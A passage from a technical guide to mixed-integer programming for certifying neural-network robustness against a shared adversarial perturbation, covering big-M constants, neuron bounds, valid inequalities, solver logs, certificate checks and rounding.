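| 4 | 1.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.870 |
| Relaxed count | | 2.463 | 2.494 | 3.740 |
| True count | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the smallest valid constants, the relaxed count peaks at about 2.49, when δ = 0.4. The true count is a whole number, so no δ causes more than 2 errors. Since δ = 1 causes 2, the solver can stop without branching.

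With M = 10 for every input, the relaxed maximum is 3.74, which rounds down only to 3, so the solver has to branch. Setting s₁ = 0 lowers the bound to 2.83, but setting s₁ = 1 leaves it at 3.74. Splitting the s₁ = 1 case on s₂ gives one subproblem with a bound of 2.83 and one with no solution. The proof takes five subproblems instead of one. As M grows, the relaxed maximum approaches 4, the size of the batch.

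More classes weaken the relaxation further. The constraint c_i ≤ Σ_j s_ij sums the fractions for all wrong classes, so with nine of them c_i can reach 1 when every s_ij is only 1/9. This is possible whenever each margin is at most 8/9 of its constant. Removing a class that can never win also removes its fraction from this sum.

### Choosing M

Any upper bound on the margin over the perturbation set is a valid M_ij, but bounding the margin directly can give a smaller constant than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose the correct class scores 2h + 1 and the wrong class 1.5h, where h is the output of a neuron between 0 and 4. The correct class's score is at most 9 and the wrong class's is at least 0, so bounding them separately gives M = 9. The margin is 0.5h + 1, which is at most 3, so bounding it directly gives M = 3.

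For an exact program, a user can maximise each margin over the linear relaxation of the network and take the result as M. A short MILP run can give a smaller M if the user takes the solver's upper bound rather than its incumbent. The largest margin in a random sample of perturbations is not a valid M, because other perturbations may give a larger margin. Sampling can still prove that a chosen M is too small, by finding a margin above it.

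A constant that is too small excludes perturbations, as M = 1 did earlier, but the answer may still look right. Suppose M₃ is 1.5 instead of 1.8. When s₃ = 0, the constraint for input 3 requires δ ≥ −0.7, which excludes every δ that causes an error on input 4. The program still returns the correct maximum of 2, because inputs 2 and 3 are misclassified at δ = 1. If the batch also contained an input with margin 0.95 + δ, the true maximum would be 3, at δ = −1, but the program would still return 2.

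Many solvers accept the condition "if s = 1, then m ≤ 0" directly, without a constant M. This avoids an invalid M, but the solver may use a looser relaxation than a carefully computed M would give.

### Tighter neuron bounds and decided indicators

The bounds l and u on each neuron matter as much as M in an exact program. Tjeng and colleagues removed one feature of their method at a time and measured the effect on a digit classifier. The times in the table are means per image.

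| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without trying intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 |
| Bounds that hold for every possible image | 1.49 s, plus 3,593 s once | 56.47 s | 649.63 |
| One symmetric constant per neuron | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 1,279.06 |

In a batch program, each copy of the network should have its own neuron bounds, computed for x_i + δ with δ in the perturbation set. The third row shows that the solver takes about 700 times as long if one set of bounds, computed for all possible images, is reused for every input.

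Training also affects the size of the program. Two of the networks had the same architecture, but one was trained to be certifiable and the other was trained adversarially. At a radius of 0.1, the first had about 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the second had about 546 and took 136 seconds. At these rates, a program for 100 images under a shared perturbation would need roughly 12,000 binary variables for the neurons of the first network and 55,000 for those of the second.

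The same bounds determine some of the indicators. The user can remove every input whose margins all stay positive. The user can also remove every input with a margin that is never positive, as long as the count increases by 1 for each input removed this way. Only the undecided inputs need constraints.

### Inequalities that remove fractional solutions

A valid inequality is a constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. The constraints that RABBit adds for groups of inputs are valid inequalities. In the four-input example, adding c₁ + c₂ ≤ 1 and c₃ + c₄ ≤ 1 lowers the relaxed maximum to 2 even with M = 10.

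Kim and Luedtke derive inequalities of this form for pairs of neurons in binarized networks. They go through the network layer by layer, keeping a set that contains every output the previous layer can produce. They fix a neuron's output if its incoming sum cannot cross the threshold anywhere in that set. They then take two neurons, assume one is on, and maximise the other's incoming sum. If the maximum is below that neuron's threshold, at most one of the two can be on. These small problems involve a single layer and no big-M constraints.

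The table compares four versions of the single program in which the wrong class is a variable, on 445 test cases with a one-hour limit per case. Its times and subproblem counts are shifted geometric means, which give the slowest cases less weight than an ordinary average would.

| Version | Verification time | Cases solved | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain program | 211.7 s | 376 | 9,228 |
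| With inequalities for single neurons | 258.9 s | 370 | 9,501 |
| With fixed neurons | 40.6 s | 388 | 78 |
| With fixed neurons and pair inequalities | 25.5 s | 431 | 7.3 |

Kim and Luedtke list the time for generating the inequalities in a separate row. It was 15.2 seconds for the last version, so the saving is large even if the 25.5 seconds exclude it. On the largest network, the average verified L1 radius rose from 2.17 to 3.88. On the one network they tested with L-infinity perturbations, fixing neurons alone lowered the verified radius from 0.026 to 0.025, but adding the pairs raised it to 0.032.

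The inequalities for single neurons did not help here, but they address a weakness of the four ReLU constraints, which are as tight as possible in terms of a neuron's incoming sum but not in terms of the separate inputs that form it. For example, let y = max(0, p + q), with p and q between −1 and 1. At p = 1 and q = −1, the output is 0, but the relaxation allows any y from 0 to 1. The inequality y ≤ q + 1 holds for all p and q in this range and forces y to 0 at that point.

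A ReLU with n nonzero weights can need 2ⁿ such inequalities, about 10²³⁶ for a neuron connected to 784 pixels. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, therefore add only those that the current fractional solution violates. Their search for a violated inequality takes time that grows only slightly faster than n, and it also works for activation functions with many steps. They report shorter solving times for exact verification, in contrast to Kim and Luedtke's result on binarized networks. These inequalities are worth timing on a few inputs before adding them to a whole batch.

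### Exact neurons or linear margin bounds

One program can describe the network exactly for some inputs and use linear lower bounds on the margins for the rest. Its maximum is still an upper bound on the number of errors.

The user can start with linear bounds for every input, solve the program and run the real network on the δ it returns. If the network misclassifies every input that the program counted, the count is the true maximum. Otherwise, the user adds an exact copy of the network for each falsely counted input and solves the program again. Every round but the last adds at least one exact copy, so a batch of n inputs needs at most n + 1 rounds if the solver finishes each one. If the solver stops early, the upper bound from any round is still a valid certificate.

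### Formulations written by a language model

*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for formulations that solve quickly. A language model writes and revises programs for Gurobi, and the system keeps the fastest ones and uses solver statistics to guide the next revision. In the neural network test, the task was to find the smallest L1 change to an input that makes a small network predict a chosen wrong class, so the objective was a distance rather than a count.

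The search used networks with layers of 20, 80 and 10 neurons, and the final test used 100 cases on networks with layers of 40, 160 and 20 neurons. With a limit of 600 seconds per case, the average time fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds, a speedup of about 3.2 times, and the number of solved cases rose from 71 to 86. The speedup of up to 5.5 times in the abstract comes from a tiling puzzle.

The winning formulation splits each feature's change into an increase and a decrease, each with its own limit, and replaces one symmetric constant per neuron with separate bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues already used separate bounds in 2017, but Yuan and colleagues, who take the problem from that 2017 paper, present a symmetric version as the standard. The test therefore does not show an improvement over the four ReLU constraints with l and u. In the new formulation, the binary variable is 0 for an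 active neuron and 1 for an inactive one.

FormuEvo accepts a formulation if its optimal values match known ones on a set of test cases. A constant that is too small for some other network could pass this test, so a certificate needs a proof that the formulation is valid. A formulation's speed may also depend on the solver. FormuEvo used Gurobi to find a travelling-salesman formulation that Gurobi solved about twice as fast as the best earlier one. With COPT, the new formulation had almost no advantage on the hardest cases.

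### Reading a run that reached its time limit

Suppose a program that maximises errors over 100 inputs produces this log:

```
Subproblems   Incumbent   Best bound      Gap      Time
          0           3         61.4    1947%       9 s
      4,210           9         28.7     219%     310 s
     38,655          12         20.3    69.2%    1450 s
     97,302          12         17.0    41.7%    3600 s
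Time limit reached
```

The certificate is the bound in the last line, which means that no allowed perturbation causes more than 17 errors. At least 83 of the 100 predictions are therefore correct under any one shared attack. The incumbent can at most supply an attack. If the program is exact, the incumbent's δ causes at least 12 errors, so the true maximum W lies between 12 and 17.

The solver has not ruled out attacks that cause 13 to 17 errors, so the log does not support a certified accuracy of 88%. The 41.7% gap is (17 − 12)/12, which measures the solver's progress, not a share of the inputs.

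If the program uses linear lower bounds on the margins, the limit of 17 is still valid, but some of the 12 errors may not be real. Suppose the network misclassifies only 9 inputs when the user runs it with the incumbent's δ. Then W lies between 9 and 17. The program's own maximum is at least 12, so more solving time could raise the guarantee from 83 correct predictions to at most 88, and a higher guarantee requires tighter margin bounds.

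Which of the two numbers is the certificate depends on the objective:

| Objective | Certificate | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise errors | Upper bound, rounded down | An attack |
| Minimise correct predictions | Lower bound, rounded up | An attack |
| Minimise changed features | Lower bound, rounded up | An attack |
| Minimise errors | Lower bound, rounded up | A perturbation that leaves few errors |

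For example, a program that minimises the number of changed pixels may stop with an incumbent of 9 and a bound of 4.2. The minimum is then at least 5, so no change to four or fewer pixels alters the label. The incumbent is an attack that changes nine pixels, but it is still unknown whether changing five to eight would be enough.

Kim and Luedtke follow the same rule, using the upper bound whenever a run reaches its limit. They also stop a run as soon as the sign of the optimum is known. Their best version determined the sign in 431 of the 445 cases but found the exact optimum in only 406. Someone who must guarantee at least 80 correct predictions out of 100 can likewise stop once the upper bound on errors falls below 21.

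Solvers report a status of "optimal" once the gap falls below a limit that the user can change. With a limit of 10%, a run with an incumbent of 50 and a bound of 54 counts as optimal, but it certifies only that there are at most 54 errors.

When a user verifies each input separately, an input that times out remains undecided and has to count as a possible error. For one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found attacks on 14.36% of the test images and could not certify robustness for 30.81%, so 16.45% remained undecided. Another verifier certified 372 of those undecided images, which is 3.72% of the 10,000-image test set. Combining the two sets of proofs therefore lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 30.81% to 27.09%.

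### Checking the result

The user first checks the incumbent by clipping its δ to the perturbation set, adding it to the original inputs and running the deployed network with its usual preprocessing. If the program for maximising errors is exact, the number of inputs the network misclassifies should be at least the incumbent's count.

A small shortfall may come from margins that are almost zero. In the four-input example, the solver may return δ = 0.8, where the margin of input 3 is exactly 0 and the prediction depends on rounding. A second program can keep the same list of errors and maximise a number t such that every margin on the list is at most −t. In the example, this changes δ to 1, where the margins of inputs 2 and 3 are −0.6 and −0.2. If the largest t is 0, the attack depends on counting ties as errors.

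A strong attack can show that a certificate is false. If a gradient-based search finds a δ that causes 18 errors, a certified maximum of 17 is wrong. Deng and colleagues used known attacks in this way to find false certificates in their comparison of L0 verifiers. An attack that causes fewer errors than the limit allows does not confirm the certificate, because attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues on a digit classifier at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, a standard gradient attack succeeded on 39.22% of the test images, while exact verification found adversarial examples for 48.98%.

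Fixing δ tests the encoding. With δ = 0, an exact program must return the number of errors the network makes on the clean inputs, with ties counted the same way. With linear lower bounds, the count may be higher but never lower. Repeating the comparison at a few hundred random perturbations, and at the corners of the perturbation set, reveals constants that are too small. In the four-input example with M = 1 for every input, fixing δ = −1 makes the program infeasible, even though the adversary is allowed to choose that δ.

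### Tolerances and rounding

MILP solvers accept a value as an integer if it is within a small tolerance, typically 10⁻⁵, of a whole number. With a large M, this tolerance can lead the solver to report an attack that does not exist. Suppose M is 10⁶ for each of the four inputs and δ = 0. The constraint for input 1 is 0.5 ≤ 10⁶(1 − s₁), which s₁ = 0.9999995 satisfies. The other three indicators can be equally close to 1, so the solver may accept all four as 1 and return 4 errors, although δ = 0 causes none.

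The resulting upper limit of 4 is valid but useless. Tolerances let the program accept more solutions, so on their own they weaken a certificate without making it false. To limit the effect, M times the tolerance should be far smaller than the margins that matter. With M = 1.9, the product is about 0.00002. Tjeng and colleagues note that tight formulations make the problem more numerically stable.

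Rounding errors are more dangerous than tolerances because they can remove solutions. If ordinary floating-point arithmetic puts a neuron's upper bound slightly below its true maximum, the program excludes some inputs. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this and barely weakens the relaxation.

Solvers also round while they compute their own bounds, but a user can check a bound without trusting the solver. In the four-input example, the big-M constraints with the smallest constants are equivalent to:

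- δ + 1.5s₁ ≤ 1
- −δ + 1.4s₂ ≤ 1
- −δ + 1.8s₃ ≤ 1
- δ + 1.9s₄ ≤ 1

Multiplying them by 0.67, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.53 and adding the results cancels δ and gives

1.005s₁ + 0.896s₂ + 1.008s₃ + 1.007s₄ ≤ 2.40.

Since each s_i lies between 0 and 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ is at most 2.40 + 0.104s₂, which is at most 2.504. This proves that no δ causes more than 2 errors.

The solver supplies approximate multipliers when it solves the relaxation. They need not be accurate, because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. If δ does not cancel completely, the user adds the largest value the remaining term can take. After branching, the user must repeat this calculation for every subproblem the solver discarded. If a subproblem has no solution, the combined constraints give a contradiction. For instance, with s₁ = s₂ = 1, the first two constraints become δ ≤ −0.5 and −δ ≤ −0.4, and their sum is 0 ≤ −0.9.

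Doing these sums with exact fractions, or rounding every step upward, gives a bound that does not depend on the solver's arithmetic. Some solvers can run the whole search in exact arithmetic, but this usually takes much longer. Neither method corrects an invalid M or a wrong network weight in the program.

Rounding a count needs similar care. A reported bound of 16.9999999 may really be 17, so the user should add a small allowance before rounding down. A relaxed maximum of 2.49 is much safer to round down, because it would have to be wrong by more than 0.5 to change the result.

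Finally, the deployed network rounds too. The program describes exact sums, while the network may add 32-bit numbers in an order that depends on the hardware. If ρ is a proven limit on the resulting change in any margin, the program can count an input as misclassified whenever a margin is at most ρ:

m_ij(δ) − ρ ≤ (M_ij − ρ)(1 − s_ij)

The count then includes every input that the deployed network could misclassify because of rounding, so its maximum is a valid upper bound for that network.

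### Common errors and their symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An attack causes more errors than the certified maximum | M or a neuron bound is too small, the program uses upper bounds on the margins, or the input scaling differs | Fix δ to the attack and find the constraint that it violates |
| The program is infeasible for an allowed δ | M or a neuron bound is too small, or the two sets of indicator constraints use different thresholds | Recompute the bounds with outward rounding |
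| The minimum is 0, or the maximum is n, for every network | The indicator constraints belong to the opposite objective | Test with margins fixed at −1 and at 1 |
| The count at δ = 0 is below the number of clean errors | Wrong labels, preprocessing or tie rule | Compare the scores input by input |
| The count at δ = 0 is above the number of clean errors | Linear margin bounds, or the same mistakes in an exact program | Use exact copies for the falsely counted inputs |
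| The real network makes fewer errors than the incumbent counts | Linear margin bounds, margins near zero, or a very large M | Maximise the size of the errors, or reduce M |
| The upper bound stays close to n | M is too large, or the neuron bounds cover all possible inputs | Compute bounds for each input and add pair inequalities |
| The certified count changes with the solver's settings, although every run reports a proven optimum | Rounding, or a loose limit on the gap | Tighten the limit and check the bound with multipliers |
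| Certified accuracy after a time-out equals n minus the incumbent, divided by n | Someone has read the attack as the certificate | Use the solver bound |
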